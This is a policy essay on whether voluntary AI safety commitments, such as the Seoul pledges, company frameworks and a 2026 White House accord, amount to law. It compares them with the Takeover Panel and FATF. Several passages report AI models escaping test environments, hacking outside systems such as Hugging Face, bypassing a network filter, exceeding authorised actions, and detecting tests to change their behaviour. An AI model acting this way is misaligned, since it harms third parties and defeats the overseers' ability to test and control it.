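In *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983), the French international lawyer Prosper Weil insisted on a threshold between law and non-law. A treaty clause is law even if it is too vague to require much, while a precise resolution is not law if states passed it on the understanding that it would not bind them. Weil feared that blurring this line would leave states unsure what they had agreed to.

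Jan Klabbers argued in *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996) that the concept of soft law is unnecessary, because law can vary in how precise it is and how serious its consequences are, but not in how binding it is. He thought that courts end up treating soft law either as ordinary law or as no law. Jean d'Aspremont, in *Softness in International Law* (2008), distinguished soft texts from soft content. A treaty that requires states to "endeavour" to cut pollution is a binding text with soft content, while a non-binding declaration is not a legal act, though it may still have legal effects as a fact. He also suspected that scholars had stretched the idea of law partly to find new things to study.

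On the other side, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), compared arrangements by how strongly they oblige, how precise they are and how much authority they give outsiders to interpret and apply them. Law becomes softer as it weakens in any of these respects. States may prefer softer agreements because they are usually quicker to reach and let states keep more independence. Fabien Terpan's *Soft Law in the European Union* (2015) classifies norms by obligation and enforcement. A norm has to be hard on both to count as hard law, and soft law covers the range between hard law and norms that are not legal at all.

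Separating a norm's validity from its influence resolves much of this disagreement. A norm is either valid or not, though its validity may be hard to establish, while its effect on behaviour, its precision and the authority of outsiders all vary by degree. Weil and Klabbers are right about validity, but Abbott and Snidal give a better guide to designing an agreement that works.

The two sides still disagree about obligation, which Abbott and Snidal think can also be stronger or weaker. Their opponents can reply that a treaty with an escape clause creates a full obligation to do less, which seems right. But even if a rule must be either law or not law, it doesn't follow that it must either impose a binding duty or have no legal effect. Courts treat the Highway Code's two-second rule as relevant but not as a command, so Klabbers's two options are too few.

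Andrei Marmor argued in *Soft Law, Authoritative Advice and Non-binding Agreements* (2019) that even a non-binding agreement can give its parties reasons to act. Suppose two friends agree to try to swim together on Saturdays but make no promises. If one of them gets a better offer, she may take it without breaking any obligation. But the agreement gives her a new reason to keep Saturdays free, and her friend can fairly expect an explanation if she never turns up. Such a reason is more easily outweighed than a promise, and it may be too weak to restrain a company with a lot of money at stake.

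### The Takeover Panel

In 1968, financial institutions in the City of London set up the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers to run a code meant to ensure that shareholders were treated fairly in company takeovers. For example, the Code came to require anyone who acquired 30% of a company's votes to make an offer to all the other shareholders. Until 2006 the Panel had no statutory powers, and it had no contracts with the companies it supervised.

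The Takeover Panel could reprimand an offender, censure it publicly or report it to another regulator. Its ultimate penalty was exclusion from the market. Bidders need banks and brokers, and the bodies these firms belonged to expected them not to act for anyone the Panel had excluded. The Panel very rarely used this penalty, but companies took its rulings seriously. In 1989 it decided that Guinness had broken the Code in its 1986 takeover of the whisky company Distillers. Guinness had to pay former Distillers shareholders about £85 million on the Panel's orders, although the Panel had no legal power to collect the money.

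In Hathaway and Shapiro's terms, this was outcasting by outsiders, since the Panel made the decision and other firms refused to deal with the offender. It also resembled the model of the bakeries. A bank that refused an offender's business gave up a fee, but it might want the Code to protect its own clients the next year. The resemblance is incomplete because a bank's own professional body could also discipline it for helping an offender, so enforcement did not have to rely on other firms' interest in preserving the rules.

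In the Datafin case (1987), the courts had to decide what sort of body the Panel was. Datafin was bidding for a printing company, McCorquodale, and complained that a rival, Norton Opax, had broken the Code by acting in concert with another buyer of the shares. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin applied for judicial review, the procedure by which English courts check whether public bodies have acted lawfully. The Panel argued that the courts could review only powers that came from statute or the royal prerogative.

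The Court of Appeal disagreed. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, said of the Panel, "Lacking any authority de jure, it exercises immense power de facto." The court held that what a body does can matter as well as where its power comes from. The Panel was performing a public function, and the government had chosen to rely on it instead of legislating. Regulators with statutory powers could also use them against firms that broke the Code. Datafin still lost, because the court found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision. Donaldson added that courts should normally let the Panel's rulings stand during a bid and give guidance for future cases afterwards, so that companies could not use litigation to delay takeovers.

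Datafin placed the Panel under legal duties, such as acting fairly, when it applied the Code, but the Code still had no statutory authority. By Kelsen's test of authorised creation, it was therefore probably still not valid law. The Code became easier to classify in 2006, when new legislation gave the Panel power to make rules and to ask a court to enforce them. The Panel kept the Code and much of its way of working. A theory that recognises only law and non-law explains the change in the Code's legal status, but bidders would have noticed little difference, which is easier to explain if law is a matter of degree.

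### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. It publishes forty recommendations on matters such as how banks should check customers' identities and how countries should prosecute money launderers. No treaty makes them binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them.

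Experts from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work in practice. FATF can place countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" and monitor them more closely while they carry out an agreed plan. Pakistan was on this list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 actions to get off it. The "black list" is for the worst cases. FATF calls on governments to make their banks examine business with these countries more closely, and in the most serious cases to restrict it. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the black list in 2022.

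FATF does not ask for extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, but investors seem to react to the listing anyway. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Listed countries tend to have other problems that deter investors. The study tried to allow for these, but its finding that inflows fall is probably more reliable than the exact figure.

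The restrictions on black-listed countries are sanctions, since FATF's own rules call for them and specify who should impose them. An investor who leaves a grey-listed country on her own initiative is not imposing a sanction, however much the country suffers. A non-binding recommendation can still lead to a legal duty if a legislature acts on it. EU law, for example, requires banks to make extra checks on business with countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which draws heavily on FATF's lists.

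Banks also have a different motive from the bakeries, which give up business to keep a shared rule alive. Banks punish the country because that is cheaper for them than checking risky customers and risking fines from their own regulators. This makes the system sturdier than a boycott that depends on solidarity.

Enforcement through the grey list is not necessarily even-handed. In 2016 FATF's assessors gave the United States the lowest rating on its recommendation on identifying companies' real owners, but FATF did not grey-list the country. Listing depends on a country's whole record, so this does not prove favouritism. Still, banks could hardly avoid the country that issues the dollar, the same difficulty Antigua faced.

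### What the two systems have in common

The Panel and FATF both work from a written text that sets out in advance what is expected. Without it, nobody could tell whether a penalty was for a breach or a grudge. Both also have a body that decides whether someone has fallen short. Otherwise each bank would have to judge for itself, and one might refuse to deal with someone while another saw nothing wrong. In both cases, others control a benefit that the offender badly wants, whether that is access to the London market or to foreign banks. Without that benefit to withhold, a finding of breach would carry no penalty.

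Breaches are also fairly easy to detect in both systems. Takeovers happen in public, and rival bidders are eager to complain. A country that wants a good rating has to let the assessors in.

Governments created FATF, and regulators with statutory powers backed the Panel, so neither system is wholly free of the state. Trujillo (2016), in *Coercion and Non-State Law*, argues against Schauer that law outside the state, such as the rules of sport and of international organisations, obtains compliance without "raw force", and that force is therefore not its central feature. The two cases support the claim about compliance, since Guinness paid and Pakistan changed its laws without police or military force. But the threat of a regulator's fine helps to explain why banks take FATF's lists seriously, so force may matter even when it is never used against the offender.

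The main lesson for other voluntary standards is that enforcers need something to withhold. Companies can write a text and appoint a panel whenever they like, but they cannot create dependence just by agreeing to it. The City's institutions already controlled a market that bidders needed, but it is an open question whether anyone has comparable power over AI developers.

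## The commitments taken alone: who can make, change and judge them

The AI commitments give nobody outside a developer that kind of power over it. Statutes and courts may attach consequences to the commitments, but the texts are worth examining on their own first, since the Takeover Code governed bids for decades before it had any statutory backing. Hart's account suggests asking who can change a rule, who decides whether someone has broken it, and how people can tell which rules count. Kelsen would also ask what is supposed to happen after a breach.

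### The Seoul commitments and the companies' frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies mostly committed to writing further rules, including their own thresholds for intolerable risk. Their strongest commitment is a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

Each company judges for itself whether it has kept these commitments. The signatories agreed to keep reviewing their "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign staff and resources to the work. They also agreed to be open with outsiders, including governments, about their approach, but they gave no outsider the power to decide whether they had kept their word. Because each company also sets its own standard, it could publish a lax one and keep its promise by meeting it.

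The frameworks companies published in response consist mostly of conditional rules. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the developer must add stronger protections against misuse and theft. The developer designs and runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the protections are adequate. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and the board approves changes to it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, while a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to internal councils.

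Inside a company, a safety framework can work quite well as a system of rules and bind staff firmly. An engineer can find out which version is in force and who may change it. She can ask the responsible executive whether a planned release complies, and she may lose her job if she evades the rules. But the company holds every power over the rules meant to restrain it.

The companies have also made some promises conditional on what their rivals do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The company promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival.

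### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of what happens to an obligation when the company bound by it can amend it. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A later version reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if a rival had already passed the same danger point without them, but the normal response to inadequate safeguards was still to stop.

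Under Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that month. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for its safety work, and regular Risk Reports on its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

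Suppose Anthropic's tests show in March that a new model could help terrorists make a weapon, and adequate safeguards will take another six months. Under the 2023 pledge, the company would have to wait until September. Under version 3.0, it would wait if it were a year ahead of everyone else. If a rival were about to release an equally capable model, Anthropic could carry on and explain its reasoning in a Risk Report.

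Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company had hoped in 2023 that its policy would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had moved more slowly than it expected. It also thought a single company might be unable to provide some safeguards for very capable models, such as security against the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

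Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw an early draft of the new policy. He told Time that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that Anthropic already had well-funded rivals when it made the pledge, and keeping it was only ever going to hurt the company if those rivals kept going. A promise to pause that lapses when competitors don't pause therefore applies mainly when the company would lose little by pausing.

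Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good, but it is hard to tell because that depends on how much its safety research is worth and how rivals would respond. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a recent blog post in which OpenAI said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and that this had set it back against competitors. That is some evidence that a company can pause alone and remain competitive, though a pause that a company can end whenever it likes sets it back less than one that lasts until the safeguards are ready.

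A good reason for dropping a promise doesn't normally entitle the person who made it to drop it. If a man has promised to drive his neighbour to hospital on Friday and finds a better use for the car, he has to ask her to release him, and can't release himself by changing his own note of the promise. Anthropic made its pledge to the public at large, so there was nobody it could ask for a release.

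The pledge is also comparable to a bus timetable, which a company undertakes to follow only until it puts up a new one. This comparison seems the better one, because Anthropic's policy always provided for amendments and the company published the new version. On this view, Anthropic broke no promise in February 2026. But it also means that in 2023 Anthropic promised only to pause unless it changed its policy first, which is much less than many people thought.

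The duty to publish a policy change gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to object, and a company that cares what they think may hesitate. But it gives little protection in an emergency, when a company that wants to release a model can amend the policy and release the model in the same week.

The change also looks hard to reconcile with the Seoul undertaking, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Version 3.0 lets the company continue in some cases where its safeguards fall short. Anthropic might answer that the Seoul text lets each company define its own thresholds, and that a model adds less risk if rivals already sell something similar. No person or body has the authority to accept or reject that answer.

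### What the signatories of the White House accord undertook

The White House accord of September 2026 was an agreement between companies, which might make it harder for any of them to change alone. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

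The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The internal controls are to monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Three signatories had recently had problems of this kind. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

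The other three layers check these controls. The internal team and the outside auditor report to the board committee, which is to ensure that the company fixes whatever they find.

This is a sensible design, but it rests on the words "believe" and "should", which the former CFIUS negotiator in Homeland Security News Wire called unfalsifiable. A company that never hires an auditor can still truthfully say it believes companies should hire one. The closing words, "committed to doing this", are firmer but originally had no deadline, so a company that had done nothing could always claim it still intended to act. The negotiator found "will" only in the promise to "meet regularly" to set standards and best practices, and even "regularly" could mean monthly or every other year.

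The word "should" would matter less if somebody had the job of interpreting it. Much of the British Highway Code uses "should", and it has legal effect because Parliament has told courts how they may use it. The accord has no such support, and its key terms can be read in very different ways. According to National Law Review, the text sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing method and no duty to publish the results. If a company paid a firm run by one of its former executives to spend a week looking at its controls, people would disagree about whether that counted as an independent assessment, and the accord gives them no way to settle it. The accord also doesn't specify what a board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem, beyond ensuring that the company fixes it.

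The signatories seem to have understood that they were not making law. They wrote that the steps might be codified later, which implies that the steps were not yet law. They also wrote that they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". A court asked to treat the accord as a contract could take both passages as evidence that nobody intended to create legal duties. But in the second passage, the companies also said fairly clearly that they thought they ought to act without being forced to.

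### The comparison with CFIUS

CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, also reaches agreements with companies, and those agreements are enforceable. If a foreign company wants to buy an American firm that stores medical records, CFIUS may let the purchase go ahead if the buyer signs a mitigation agreement, a set of conditions meant to reduce the risk to national security. The buyer might have to keep the records in the United States, let only approved staff see them and pay for an outside auditor.

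For an AI developer, a clause of this type might read: "The company shall engage an auditor approved by the Committee by 31 December, and shall give the Committee the auditor's full report by 31 March." Unlike the accord, this clause doesn't let the company pick a friendly auditor, wait another year or withhold the report. On 1 April, even people with opposing views on AI could agree on whether the company had complied.

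The buyer doesn't have to sign a mitigation agreement, but it may lose the purchase if it refuses. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) counts 25 notices in 2025 that involved mitigation measures or conditions. It also describes two transactions that presidential orders prohibited after they had been completed, requiring the buyers to sell. Breaking an agreement can also be expensive. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against the phone company T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and being slow to report some incidents.

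The company consented to both the accord and the CFIUS agreement, and they differ mainly because a statute lets CFIUS block something the company wants. Better drafting would make the accord clearer but would not create that power. The administration has disclaimed one obvious source of it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models, and Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

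Outsiders could not read the rules of that review in September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates for AI policy urged Trump to publish the framework behind the review. A secret standard might still guide the companies that have seen it, but nobody else can use it to criticise them.

### The meeting of 3 December 2026

The administration has since given the accord something like a supervisor. In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as a chair. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering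 "model control and accountability" and two other subjects.

On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now on the list in place of xAI. They set dates for the first steps, some of which the White House described in firmer language than others. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. They "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027. But as CNA quotes the White House statement, each company only "will aim to" have a committee of independent directors meet by that January date to review its compliance with the accord.

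Semafor said the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement but still called the accord nonbinding (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). That seems right. Before the meeting, companies had no deadline for hiring an auditor. From 1 January 2027, a company without one will be late, and anyone can ask the yes-or-no question of whether it has hired one. However, Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, observes that the December deadline is for hiring the auditor, not finishing an audit, that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must monitor, and that there is no clear penalty for being late.

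The meeting changed what the six companies are supposed to do, but they seem to have simply all agreed again, as friends do when they move their weekly dinner from seven o'clock to eight. Such an agreement doesn't require a rule of change, which is one of Hart's secondary rules, the rules about how to identify, change and apply other rules. A legislature can bind people who vote against it, but if Meta had refused the December date, no rule would have let the other five companies impose it.

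The board committees are closer to a rule of adjudication, since each will review whether its company has complied with the accord. But each committee judges only its own company, and nobody else has agreed to accept its findings. Auditors won't necessarily make the findings consistent. The accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could apply six different standards.

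If each company writes its own "minimum internal standards", the accord will repeat the Seoul arrangement, which let each company set its own limits. If the six agree on a single list and use it to criticise a company that falls short, they will have started to develop a shared test of what the accord requires. Even without a penalty, that would be the most important step so far towards a rule of recognition.

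Clayton may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Stockbrokers in the United States already have one, FINRA, which writes rules, hears cases and can expel a firm. Expulsion is serious because federal law requires most firms that deal in shares with the public to be members. Without a similar law, a developer expelled from an AI organisation could carry on training models. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more hopeful about self-regulation and considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards it, though he thinks other questions remain open.

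OpenAI's recent proposal focuses more on what shared rules should contain. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A common measure would make it much harder for a company to choose a threshold that suits it. But someone would still have to decide whether a developer's evidence was sufficient, and the developer would have to accept that decision even if it disliked it.

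The table sets out where things stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Who can change it | Who decides whether there was a breach | What follows from a breach | How to tell what counts as a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No amendment procedure; each company sets its own thresholds | Each company | No stated penalty | The signed text, plus whatever each company publishes |
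| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic's board | Anthropic, with some outside review | Internal reporting; no penalty for the company | Anthropic's latest published version |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | No stated penalty for the company | OpenAI's latest published version |
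| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025 version) | Google | Internal councils | No stated penalty for the company | Google's latest published version |
| White House accord (2026) | The signatories, by agreeing again | Each company's board committee, using auditors' reports | The company is to fix the problem; no penalty | The signed page, plus the White House's account of the December meeting |

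### Whether anyone excludes developers that break their word

There is little sign that others shut out developers that break their promises the way City of London firms shut out bidders who defied the Takeover Panel. If they did, a lack of penalties in the commitments would matter less.

The obvious industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through it, though other accounts of the December meeting do not mention this. The forum might one day make membership depend on keeping the accord. For now, a developer that left would lose some shared research and a seat at some meetings, which is a small loss compared with the gain from being first to market. The members also compete with each other, and the largest would be the hardest to expel.

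Governments have more to withhold because they buy a lot of software. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes a 2025 executive order that requires US agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Washington is therefore willing to attach conditions to its purchases, but these are not the safety conditions in the accord. Governments can also use their purchasing power to penalise developers for keeping voluntary limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its own restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

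Insurers could require AI developers to meet safety standards as a condition of cover, much as shipowners have long had to keep their vessels up to the standards of an independent inspection body to get insurance in most cases. So far, insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI risk. The American company Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording, issued clauses for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Such an exclusion applies equally to the products of careful and careless developers, so it gives them no reason to keep their safety promises.

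The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that depend on the administration's goodwill may take this seriously, but they can't look up what the consequences would be or who would decide on them.

### How well the commitments fit Hart's account

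Hart thought that people can have obligations without penalties, so by his account these commitments could impose obligations even though they carry no penalties. Whether they do depends on how developers and the people around them behave, specifically whether they treat a breach as a fault and press for compliance. This can't be determined from the texts.

The texts show that the commitments fall well short of a legal system in Hart's sense. Each company has working rules of change and adjudication for its own staff, but the companies have almost no such rules in common. Their shared rules are closer to what Hart called a set, in which each rule binds only if the parties accept that rule.

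There is no shared test for what counts as a commitment by an AI developer, as there is for a British statute, where people can check whether Parliament enacted it. This leads to disputes over whether a commitment has been broken. Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that her company will never release a certain kind of model, and a year later it does. Some people will call this a broken commitment and others a change of plan. The same argument could arise over a goal in Anthropic's roadmap, or over a company that says it "will aim to" hold a board meeting in January and holds it in June.

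Even international law, Hart's example of a set of rules, restricts a party's power to change its own obligations in a way the AI commitments do not. States recognise general rules about when a country may leave a treaty, and a government that rewrote its obligations alone would face the objection that it had no right to. Anthropic's critics could argue that it was wrong to weaken its pledge, but they could not point to any accepted rule that denied it the right to do so.

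### How well they fit Kelsen's account

On Kelsen's account, the commitments could be law either by forming a coercive order of their own or by belonging to an existing one.

The commitments are not a coercive order of their own. Even blood revenge, which Kelsen counted as a sanction, came with a norm about who should carry it out. If OpenAI fails to hire an auditor, no norm in the accord directs or permits Google, the task force or anyone else to act against it.

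To belong to an existing legal order, a commitment must be created in a way that order authorises and must affect when officials impose sanctions. Private companies can create legal norms by making contracts, so the accord could qualify even though no legislature wrote it. But it is hard to treat as a contract, because the government appears to have promised nothing in return for the companies' undertakings, and the signatories treated legal force as something that might come later. The Seoul commitments and the published frameworks face the same difficulty, since a company does not ordinarily make a contract by announcing a policy to the public.

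The frameworks may have some legal effect inside the company. If an engineer's employment contract requires her to follow company policies, and the safety framework is one of them, she has a legal duty to follow it. Kelsen could call the framework a non-independent norm, because it helps determine whether her employer may lawfully dismiss her. This would be an odd result, because the framework would bind the engineer but not the company it was meant to restrain.

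Congress could change this with a single sentence requiring every frontier developer to carry out the accord's four layers or pay a fine for each day of delay. The page that the executives signed in September would not need to change. Its descriptions of the auditor and the board committee would then help determine who had to pay, and courts would have to decide what "independent" means.

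## Whether developers keep the commitments and treat them as duties

Kelsen's test of efficacy and Hart's internal point of view both depend on whether developers do what they promised, and why. Nobody can tell this from the texts of the commitments alone.

### What would count as evidence

For Kelsen, the evidence is how companies behave. Nobody has the job of applying the AI commitments to a company that breaks them, so their efficacy depends entirely on whether companies obey, and commitments that most companies ignored would not govern anyone. Motives are irrelevant, at least on Burazin's reading, so a developer that tests its models only to impress investors obeys a testing rule just as fully as one that feels bound by its word.

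Applying Hart's theory requires evidence about attitudes, which is harder to get. A company would show a sign of acceptance if it gave its commitment as the reason for doing something, criticised a rival for breaking a similar one, or admitted that it was wrong to breach its own. Companies can easily say such things, so these statements are stronger evidence of acceptance when keeping the promise is expensive.

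Suppose a developer delays a model for a month to finish the tests it promised, and loses customers to a rival. If its chief executive explains that the company had given its word, that is good evidence that the company accepts the commitment as a duty. The evidence is much weaker if the model also kept crashing, because the company would probably have delayed it anyway. Wanting to fix the crashes doesn't disprove acceptance, though, since Hart allowed that people can accept a rule out of self-interest.

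### Conduct under the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence about companies' conduct. It scores the 16 companies that had signed the Biden White House's eight commitments, which include security testing, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated content.

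Wang and colleagues first divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the text. The commitment on testing, for example, became three indicators: whether the company attacks its own models to find weaknesses, whether outsiders do so too, and whether the tests cover all the risks named in the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if material it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it met it. The team searched for this material by hand and with an AI search tool, and did not count leaks or press reports. Two members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

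The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories scored higher because the commitments fitted their businesses better. If they are right, the gap may be weak evidence of how seriously each group took its commitments.

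Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and none received full marks. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the company scores they describe, which total 8 out of a possible 48 points.

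A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues scored public disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. A company might guard its weights very well and say nothing about it, partly because a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories also do little model development, so they may have few weights to protect.

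The scores can also overstate how well companies keep their commitments. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. When a company's conduct both helped and hurt, Wang and colleagues gave it credit for the helpful part. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

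The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies advertise their products' abilities without being asked. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. This is better evidence that the commitments had an effect, because advertising does not explain it. The study suggests that the leading developers did a good deal of what they had promised, and that many others either did much less or did not disclose what they had done.

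### What the safety frameworks promise

A company can keep all its commitments if it promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the commitments in the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

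The twelve frameworks' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could promise far more by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

These scores measure promises rather than conduct, but they affect how much anyone can learn from conduct. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses, so its conduct is weak evidence of whether it honors commitments. Kelsen thought a norm was pointless if people could not help complying with it, and such a promise is almost impossible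 to break.

The more recent *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to the developers' voluntary commitments. It rates the commitments as the weakest of the six in institutional design, though Rost made all the ratings himself and offers his general conclusions as hypotheses. He also argues that compliance is hard to measure because recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour. A developer could therefore run every test it promised and still not know whether its model was below the danger threshold.

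### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

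OpenAI's September pause went further, covering most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. AP instead linked it to agents probing US government websites over the summer. Later in September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

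All this fits the companies' Seoul commitment to stop when they cannot keep a model's risks below their thresholds, so it is some evidence that the commitments are effective. If OpenAI was right, the September pause also made it lose ground to competitors.

The pauses are weaker evidence that either company felt bound by a promise. The reasons given in these reports are the intrusions and the need for better safeguards, which would have been good reasons to stop even for a company that had promised nothing. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and official investigations. GPT-6.1 Astra would also have been hard to sell to businesses that needed an agent to stay out of private systems such as payroll. Both companies may also have thought they had a duty to prevent harm, but that duty does not depend on having made a promise.

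Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its progress on the promises made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling" them. It was treating the promises as standards by which others could judge it. But a progress report requires very little of a company, especially when the company writes it.

### The pledges to admit evaluators

Companies referred to earlier promises more directly when they began to give outsiders access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, speaking of "employee-like access". Six days later, over 100 researchers and practitioners published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full control over what they write,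 no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) opens by citing the September pledge and the White House accord. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer citing its commitments when it acted on them. METR will publish its results, so Anthropic also risks real embarrassment.

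Anthropic's other arrangements are harder to reconcile with its pledge. Its first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. That seems to fail the open letter's condition about other business, although the letter-writers set that condition, not Anthropic.

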